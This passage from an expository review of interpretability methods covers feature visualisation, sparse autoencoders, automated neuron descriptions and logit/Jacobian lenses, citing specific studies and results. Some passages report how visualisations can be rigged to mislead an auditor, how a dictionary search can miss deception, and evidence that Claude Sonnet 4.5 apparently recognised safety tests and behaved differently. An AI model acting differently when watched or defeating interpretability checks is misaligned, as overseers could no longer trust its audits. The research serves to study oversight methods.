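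A few unusual sentences supplied many of the top-ten examples. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others supplied 48% of them. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left these sentences out.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. This would have caught the mistake with neuron 221, but researchers can only test on the datasets they have. Optimised images seem to avoid this limit, because the method doesn't select them from a dataset.

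### Pictures that show something else

Optimised images have the opposite weakness, because they can be so unlike normal inputs that the network processes them differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by deliberately building networks whose visualisations were wrong.

They started with two units in the last layer of Inception v1, one for feathers ($F$) and one for donuts ($D$). They added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for images made by optimisation. A new unit $A$ then combines the three, in essence as follows:

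$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For an optimised image, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. A researcher who visualises $A$ sees a donut, although with photographs the unit responds only to feathers.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy at classifying images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make the visualisations show any picture, including the Mona Lisa. Their second method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, so the researchers added parts that stay at zero in the normal activation range and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then had almost the same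 visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

A company could use such a trick to hide something from an auditor, but nobody expects an ordinary network to contain one. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an unmodified Inception v1. For each class, such as cats, they compared the activations that photographs of cats produced in every layer with those produced by the optimised cat image. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, about the same as photographs of a different class, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

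They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This seems too strong, because an optimised image could activate the right late-layer features through unusual pixels, and Borowski and colleagues' participants used such images to predict responses to photographs. But the check shows that we can't use an optimised image to trace how the network gets from a photograph to the same result.

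### Looking beyond the maximum

Even a perfect method for finding the input that activates a component most strongly would leave most of the component's behaviour unknown. For example, two components could respond most strongly to the same picture of a dog, but only one of them might also respond moderately to every photograph of a carpet.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on how well we can predict a component's activation from its strongest and weakest inputs. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 1. If we guess 0.5 for every image, we are never wrong by more than 0.5. They prove that knowing the strongest and weakest inputs can't guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if we also know that the component belongs to a neural network. However we make predictions from those two inputs, there is a function with the same extremes for which the predictions are wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere.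 Of the kinds of function they studied, only constants and straight lines in one variable can be predicted exactly.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but trained networks may behave much better than the worst possible function. It also applies only to someone who knows only the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with dataset examples. Later work has shown how to manipulate dataset examples too, so even this combination isn't safe.

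Dataset examples also let researchers examine "a whole spectrum of activations", as Olah and colleagues pointed out in 2017, while optimisation usually gives only an extreme. For text, the middle of the spectrum matters because which examples are strongest depends on the dataset. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten sentences in one dataset with its top ten in another, the two ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron less than any of the ten from the other.

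Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether word frequencies changed steadily across a neuron's whole activation range. They sorted each dataset's sentences by the neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the five groups 1.7% of the time. In each dataset, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, which is still far more than expected by chance.

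Some directions in BERT have a stable relation to language, but using the whole range doesn't remove the dependence on the dataset. The words with the most stable relations were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "that". Someone reading a list of ten sentences about songs probably wouldn't notice them.

### What people understand in newer vision models

Before giving people several kinds of evidence at once, Colin and colleagues checked the older two-choice test. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which should have given participants almost no information. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weak examples. An earlier study had ranked the ResNet slightly higher, but the transformer comes out ahead when scores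 are measured from these baselines. Elimination can't explain all of Borowski and colleagues' results, because their participants scored above chance even without weak examples.

In the new test, people saw an optimised image, nine strongly activating photographs, and maps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. Some then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence. The features were latents from sparse autoencoders, not neurons. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people and six vision transformers. Two of the models, the ViTs, had learned to classify labelled images, and the other four are foundation models, which developers train for reuse across many tasks.

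| Model | Clicks (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could locate features well above chance in every model, so the displays convey some information. But they were most confident about DINOv2, where their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least, so feeling that one understands a feature is poor evidence of understanding it.

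People scored higher with models whose features were active in small, definite regions, and with models that represented similarities between broad categories as people do. For instance, people consider a buffalo and a spider more alike than either is to grass. Performance on standard vision tasks did not predict the scores, though six models are too few to rule out a connection.

If that second pattern holds in more models, these tests partly measure how closely a model's categories resemble ours. A low score could mean that a feature is incoherent, or that it is precise but matches no human concept. Colin and colleagues raise the second possibility for the foundation models, but their scores can't distinguish it from the first. The sparse autoencoders might also be responsible for low scores, since all six had the same TopK design, which may have suited some models better than others.

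## Sparse decomposition without labels

The latents that Colin and colleagues showed to people came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which divide activations into parts without labelled examples. The researcher training an SAE doesn't specify which concepts it should find, but she does choose what counts as a good division, and this affects which latents she gets.

### How a layer could hold more features than neurons

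SAEs rely on the superposition hypothesis. To see how superposition could work, suppose a layer has only two neurons and stores three features, A, B and C, along directions 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is active, the activation is (1, 0). Its projection is 1 onto A's direction and −0.5 onto each of the other two, and a ReLU in the next stage sets the negative values to zero. The same holds for B and C, so two neurons can carry three features as long as only one is active at a time. If A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its projection onto each of their directions is about 0.5, half the feature's true strength. If all three are active, they cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

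The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second's activation rises for B and falls for C, so neither stands for a single feature. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a very large number of directions can be almost perpendicular to one another, so any two of them interfere much less.

The superposition hypothesis presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks store concepts as directions. If both are true and only a few features are active at once, researchers should be able to learn the directions from the activations.

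### Encoder, dictionary and loss

An SAE is a small network with two steps. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each latent, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one latent, and together these columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

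$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, $\lambda$.

Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder might take the dot product of the activation with each direction, multiply it by 5 and subtract 4.

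1. The readings are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.
2. After the multiplication and subtraction they become −1, 0 and 1.
3. ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the strengths are 0, 0 and 1.
4. The decoder adds up the directions in these proportions and gets (0.6, 0.8) exactly.

With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1. The first two latents could also reconstruct the activation, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, but the loss would then be 0.14. The penalty therefore favours using one latent for this activation instead of two. Whether an SAE has a latent for the combination depends on how often the combination occurs in the training data, since a latent for a rare combination would reduce the average loss too little to justify including it in the dictionary.

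The penalty also distorts the strengths. Lowering the third latent's strength from 1 to 0.95 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong, but the loss falls to 0.0975. TopK SAEs avoid this because they have no penalty, but the researcher has to choose $k$, the number of latents to keep, instead of $\lambda$.

### The early results

Sparse coding dates from the 1990s, and in the early 2010s researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) directly on images and found latents for edges. The recent wave of work began in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of small language models. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that many of these latents had short, clear meanings, such as "Arabic text" or citations in scientific papers. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial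 model, and Gao and colleagues to GPT-4. One of Anthropic's latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic increased its activation, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer.

Nobody had given these SAEs labelled examples of Arabic or bridges, so the results seemed to address the main complaint about probes. Some researchers hoped for much more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote a 2022 goal to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might eventually let people check that a model will never lie.

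The bridge experiment is better evidence than a list of the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, because it shows how the model's output changes when the latent is changed. But it doesn't show that the latent is active whenever the model is processing something about the bridge, and a safety check would require evidence of that.

### Why the animal latent ignores dogs

A latent can fail to fire on inputs that seem to fit its meaning perfectly. Suppose a layer represents "animal" along (1, 0) and whatever is distinctive about dogs along (0, 1). A text about a cat then gives the activation (1, 0), and a text about a dog gives (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both:

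| Animal latent | Dog latent | Strengths for a dog | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | animal 1, dog 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | animal 0, dog 1.41 | 1.41 |

The first dictionary matches the layer's real features, but the second has the lower loss. If a quarter of all texts are about animals and one in twenty is about dogs, the average total strength is 0.30 with the first dictionary and about 0.27 with the second. For the second, the encoder only has to read the animal latent along (1, −1), which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog.

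The animal latent now fires on cats, horses and whales but never on dogs. A researcher who looks at the examples that activate it most strongly will see only animals and reasonably call it "animal". She can't tell from those examples that dogs are missing.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered this problem and named it feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first showed it with artificial data made from four known features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature could occur only with the first, as "dog" occurs only with "animal", the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of both features. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss when features depend on each other in this way,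 so training the SAE better would not remove it.

They then looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using published SAEs and the task of naming a word's first letter, which has undisputed answers. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a probe could read its first letter from the activation. Another latent, which responds to forms of "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main S latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

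Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. Zeroing it had little effect after the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's direction. This is good evidence that the information about the letter had moved into the "short" latent and that the model was using it there.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. They think their count is too low, because it includes only cases where one latent takes over completely. They also chose the thresholds for counting a case by looking at the data, so the exact rates matter less than the presence of absorption in all of them.

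The test required a label. We can say that the S latent should have fired on "short" only because we already have the concept of starting with S, and a probe trained on that concept revealed the omission. Without the concept, we could describe the latent as detecting "words that start with S, except 'short'", and its not firing on "short" wouldn't count as an error. For most latents, nobody has a complete list of the inputs that should activate them.

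Feature splitting, unlike absorption, replaces a general latent in a small SAE with several specific ones in a larger SAE. For example, a "maths" latent might split into "algebra" and "geometry". One of the Gemma SAEs had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l. Splitting is mostly harmless if a researcher can find all the specific latents, since either level of detail may suit her purpose.

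The penalty also discourages dense features, those active on most inputs, because it grows every time a feature is active. This may be why SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, calls this part "dark matter" and found that a linear function of the activation could predict much of it. SAEs of different sizes and sparsities also tended to reconstruct the same tokens poorly. He suggests that SAEs systematically miss dense features.

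### Different sizes, different seeds

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not recover a network's real, or "canonical", units. If an SAE did, a larger SAE ought to find the same units and some more. They showed that latents change with dictionary size, and that researchers can merge latents from different dictionaries.

Work by Bussmann and colleagues suggests that latents aren't the smallest units either. They trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and it broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". These parts are sensible, but the second SAE was also trained to favor sparsity, so we have no more reason to treat them as the final units than we had for the first SAE's latents.

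Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had about 32,000 latents and was trained on the same layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with its best available counterpart in the other. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

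Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the latents that didn't recur still seemed meaningful. For example, one responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. So a clear description doesn't show that another run would have found the same latent.

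SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the incomplete overlap to the loss, which has many local minima where training can stop. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

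In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which latents fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent from one run had a close match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents recurred in either almost every run or almost none. Their definition of a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it used only the decoder, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

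The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

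Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. This resembles the rotation problem with two normal variables, where the data determine the plane but not the axes. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore argue that these latents are not just noise. However, the space they cover is large, with a dimension about 60% of the layer's by the study's measure, so recovering it is a much weaker result than recovering the same latents.

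### The days of the week

Some features may not be single directions. Engels and his collaborators used SAEs to find features with more than one dimension, and reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. In his thesis, Engels describes these circles as causal, meaning that the models use them.

A circle suits the days of the week because Monday follows Sunday. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is a seventh of a turn further on, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Their first coordinates are the same, so the two days can't be distinguished by the first axis alone, and their second coordinates differ only in sign. Neither axis has an obvious meaning, but together they make calendar arithmetic easy because adding two days is always a rotation by two sevenths of a turn.

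A sparse autoencoder could give each day of the week its own latent. It would then need only one active latent per day, and all seven would be easy to name. A researcher who read only the names would know that the model distinguishes the days but would miss that it represents them in a circle. To find the circle, she would have to compare the latents' directions.

Such features could also explain some of the dependence on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues as arguing that several different sets of latents can describe the same multidimensional concept equally well. If so, we should expect different runs to learn different sets.

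Engels describes the circles as refuting the hypothesis that all features are one-dimensional, and they do if a feature has to be a meaningful unit. Counting each axis as a separate feature would save the hypothesis, but then some features would mean nothing on their own. The result doesn't show how common multi-dimensional features are, and the days and months are unusually regular.

### The strong feature hypothesis

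The hope of listing every feature depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network computes consists of operations on features, each stored along one direction and each with a meaning that a person could understand in isolation. This is stronger than the claim that some directions are meaningful. If it is true, a large enough dictionary of features with good descriptions would be a complete account of the network.

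One objection is that a larger dictionary isn't necessarily closer to the truth. With one latent for every activation in the training data, an SAE could rebuild each activation perfectly using a single latent, and we would have learned nothing. Something similar can happen on a smaller scale. Suppose pictures show one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary of six latents describes each picture with two of them, such as "red" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination, such as "red square", and describe each picture with one. Its descriptions are sparser, but they no longer show that red squares and red circles are both red.

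Critics also object to describing each latent in isolation. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, and a network might need something similar. The counter wouldn't correspond to anything in the input. Its meaning would come from its role in the computation, so someone who looked at the texts that activate it would probably find no pattern, or a misleading one.

The broadest objection comes from the philosophy of mind, where Daniel Dennett argued that a system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly anywhere. For example, a chess program may choose a move by searching millions of continuations. It chooses the move for good reasons, but those reasons need not be stored anywhere in its memory. If a language model's tendency to deceive people worked in this way, even a perfect dictionary might contain no deception latent.

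These arguments show only that the strong hypothesis could be false. A language model may store more of its knowledge explicitly than a chess program does. Even so, the chess example is enough to undermine safety checks that rely on not finding a latent. Finding a latent that tracks deception is useful, but researchers who search the whole dictionary and find none can't conclude that the model never deceives.

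### What newer designs assume

Several newer methods change how an SAE divides up activations. One group orders the latents and requires the first few to give a reasonable reconstruction on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. This works against absorption because, when only the early latents are available, the animal latent has to help reconstruct activations for dogs. These methods assume that concepts run from general to specific and that the general ones should come first. Another method, by Fel and colleagues, ties each direction to examples in the data, which makes results more consistent across runs. It assumes that meaningful directions lie close to activations that occur in the data.

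A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. It uses a layer of sparse latents to predict the output of one part of the network, usually an MLP, from that part's input. The latents therefore describe a step in the computation instead of a state. Researchers can put the transcoder in place of the MLP and trace how latents in one layer affect latents in the next. To treat the result as an explanation, they have to assume that the MLP's work divides into many small operations, only a few of which matter for each input, and that the transcoder computes its outputs in roughly the way the MLP does. Matching outputs alone can't establish that the two computations are similar.

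Crosscoders learn a single dictionary for several layers. This makes sense if the same feature persists across layers, even when its direction changes.

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights and leaves the activations whole. It writes the weights as a sum,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

and looks for components that add up to the original weights, that are individually simple, and of which only a few are needed for any given input. A component might be simple because it reads from and writes to only a few directions. One component could then turn the whole circle of days by one step, without first cutting the circle into seven pieces.

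Decomposing a network's weights drops the assumption that the basic units are directions in the activations. It still assumes that the network's mechanisms sum to its weights and that only a few operate at a time. The researcher also has to define simplicity, and a different definition could give different components. Like latents, the components come without names.

### Concepts nobody specified

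By 2025, many researchers had lost confidence in SAEs for practical reasons. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Probes that used an SAE's latents did no better than probes that used the model's activations directly, even when there was little data or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues found that, across 500 concepts, four simpler methods were better than an SAE at detecting the concept, and that asking the model to mention a concept worked better than turning up a latent. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

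In their position paper, Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests begin with a concept someone has already specified. It isn't surprising that SAEs lose on such tests, since an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activation, and usually contains less. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept she needs.

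Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a whole text. They selected the latents that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. These descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

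An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses. Once a researcher has the hypothesis that headlines about animals get more clicks, she can label each headline herself as about animals or not, and ignore the latent. If the latent had missed headlines about dogs, her labels would include them. But this helps only with concepts that the SAE finds. An SAE trained with a different seed might have found others, and she has no way of knowing which ones she missed.

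A concept that Peng and colleagues call "unknown" may be familiar once someone sees it. For example, a psychologist would recognize "surprise" even if they hadn't expected it to predict clicks. The paper's argument is therefore about finding unexpected answers, and it doesn't show that SAEs reveal concepts people lack. The discoveries in the headline study were also about headlines and readers, so they could be correct even if the latents were a poor guide to how the embedding model works.

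The defence seems right about exploratory research, where an incomplete list of good guesses is still useful. But accepting it means giving up the original goal of listing everything in the model. It also offers less to someone with a specific worry, such as whether a model is being deceptive, because she already knows which concept she wants to find.

### Whether stable units exist after all

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, three of the five people who wrote that defence, have since tried to revive the more ambitious claim. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list of $M$. It proves that this list is the only efficient one if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, and their directions don't overlap too much. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than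 $K$ latents at a time, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents in total will sometimes need at least $2K$.

For example, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could save effort by using a single word for "pavement-tree", until they needed to describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "pavement" and "tree" are more useful in the long run, even in a small vocabulary.

The requirement about varied strengths also resolves the example of the nine coloured shapes. A single "red square" latent can replace separate latents for "red" and "square" only if redness and squareness always appear in the same proportion. If some pictures are faintly red and very square and others are the reverse, one direction can't describe them all.

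The theory predicts that larger SAEs will keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer features. To test this, the researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. Around 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, the figure was usually close to zero and never above 15%.

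General features can disappear when specific ones take over. In one case, SAEs became worse at detecting words that begin with "a" as the dictionary grew, but improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per input as the larger ones. This suggests that too strict a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting.

Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not fix absorption. The two groups make different assumptions about feature strengths. In the dog example, absorption works because the dog feature is never stronger than the animal feature. If the animal feature had strength 1 and the dog feature had strength 2, a combined latent strong enough to supply all of the dog feature would supply too much of the animal feature, and latents can't be negative to correct for it. The newer theory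 allows specific features to be stronger than general ones, and its guarantee for general features depends on that. Whether real features behave this way has to be tested, and the answer may vary between features.

The findings about stability are easier to reconcile. Paulo and Belrose compared all the latents in two large SAEs, including many rare ones, while the new study tested whether the latents of a small SAE survive in larger ones. Common latents were more stable in both studies and in the one by Gerasimov and colleagues. An SAE's common latents could therefore be reliable even if its many rare ones are not. A harmful behaviour that the model rarely shows would probably depend on rare latents.

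Even the core might not consist of concepts in the ordinary sense. In the theory, features are atomic because they allow short descriptions of the activations, whether or not they mean anything to people. The evidence so far comes from embedding models, while Chanin and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, studied models that generate text one token at a time. SAEs may behave differently in those models.

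## Describing components in natural language

A large model has too many neurons and latents for people to read the examples that most strongly activate each one, so researchers now usually ask another language model to describe what each one responds to. Other methods skip the individual components and describe a whole activation in words.

### Writing a description and scoring it

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that many later researchers adopted the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

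1. Collect short texts that activate the neuron strongly.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4 and ask what the neuron responds to. It might answer "references to the 1980s".
3. Give that description to a second model, the simulator, along with a text. The simulator doesn't see the neuron's activations and has to predict them, token by token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the description was no help.

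Most of the descriptions scored poorly. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (roughly one in 300) had a description that scored 0.8 or more. A low score could mean that GPT-4 missed an obvious pattern, or that the neuron responds to something that has no short description in English.

High scores are hard to interpret too. Feldhus and Kopf object that the simulator is another model nobody understands, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns. From a description as vague as "emphatic language", a simulator might guess which words the neuron responds to even though a person could not.

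Descriptions written by a model also change with the wording of the prompt and are often too general. Feldhus and Kopf suggest checking whether the describing models favour simple concepts, such as city names, over relations, such as subject-verb agreement. If they do, their descriptions could make a network look as if it mostly tracked names.

### How a high score can hide a bad description

Suppose a neuron responds only to Canadian cities, but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "names of cities". Many of the test texts activate the neuron strongly, so nearly all the cities in them are Canadian. Out of 1,000 tokens, 20 are Canadian cities and 2 are cities elsewhere. The simulator predicts an activation of 10 for all 22 cities and 0 for the other tokens. The real activation is 10 for the Canadian cities and 0 for everything else, so the correlation between predicted and real activations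 is 0.95.

Suppose we test the same description on travel writing, where 1,000 tokens include 20 Canadian cities and 180 other cities. The simulator makes the same mistake 180 times instead of twice, and the correlation falls to 0.29.

It helps to measure purity and coverage separately. Purity is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, and in the travel writing it is only 10%. Coverage is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and here it is 100%. The description "Toronto" would have perfect purity but poor coverage.

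Feldhus and Kopf trace tests of this kind to a framework that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023. Huang and colleagues read each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all inputs that match the description and on no others. They also tested the claim that the neuron causally affects how the model handles the concept. When they applied both tests to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect.

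The second result is less serious than it seems, because a network may spread each concept over many neurons, so that changing one leaves the others in place. Researchers can run a similar test on latents by increasing a latent's activation and checking whether the model's text changes as the description predicts. Feldhus and Kopf consider such tests the most rigorous, but say that most automated scores measure only correlation.

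Elhelo and Geva use an attention head's weights, without any example texts, to infer which tokens it maps to which others, such as countries to their capitals. An unrepresentative dataset therefore can't skew the results, but the method compares each head with a predefined list of relations.

### Reading an activation in the model's own vocabulary

A language model already has a way of turning activations into words. Its last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. In 2020, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to earlier layers:

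$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

Barez and colleagues illustrate the logit lens with a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct next token, C, might enter the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and rise to first place by the last layer. The method requires no labels, no choice of concept, and no second model to write a description.

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. Suppose activations have two numbers, and in the last layer the direction (1, 0) represents "cat" and (0, 1) represents "dog". If a middle layer has the activation (0.9, 0.2), the logit lens shows "cat". But if the remaining layers swap the two numbers, the model will output "dog".

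The tuned lens corrects for this by training a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final output. But if a model is working out 3² − 2, a lens trained this way will tend to show the answer, 7, and skip the 9 that the model needed to get there.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a third version, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each number in the final activation would change if we slightly changed each number in an earlier one. They calculated it for the current token and all later ones, and averaged it over 1,000 texts:

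$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, norm rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, $J_\ell$ would swap the two numbers back, and the lens would show "dog".

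A single text mixes the model's general disposition to produce a word with whatever it is doing with that word at the moment. Averaging over many contexts keeps mainly the general disposition, so the J-lens shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across those contexts.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. The number nine appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so the lens wasn't just repeating the text. The method also doesn't use a model to write descriptions, so "nine" couldn't have come from such a model's general knowledge.

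The lens's vocabulary is still limited to the model's tokens. Barez and colleagues point out that a word such as "photoperiodism" may consist of several tokens, and someone who sees only "photo" can't tell whether the model is representing plants or cameras. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the words the lens produces are mostly noise.

Someone also has to turn the list of words into a claim. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which Gurnee and colleagues took as a sign that the model had detected it was in a test. That reading is natural, and they support it by showing that removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. The two words alone, though, could equally have referred to a made-up person in the story.

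### Representations a model doesn't put into words

Each token has its own direction in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually up to 25. They compare it to the global workspace theory from neuroscience, in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They list several differences from the brain and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

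They first checked whether the J-space controls what the model reports. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, it said it had been thinking of rugby. They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five words in 59% of trials, while an equally strong swap of the remainder did so in 5%.

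Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that directions chosen for their effect on words can be expected to affect words. In a stronger test, they compared tasks after showing the model a Spanish passage and replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. It could also still detect an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

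So the model must have used another representation of the language for writing, one that the swap didn't reach. The J-lens showed "Spanish" in all of these tasks, even those where the swap made no difference, so a researcher who read only the words would have credited the wrong representation.

In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the model's answer but not where it broke the lines.

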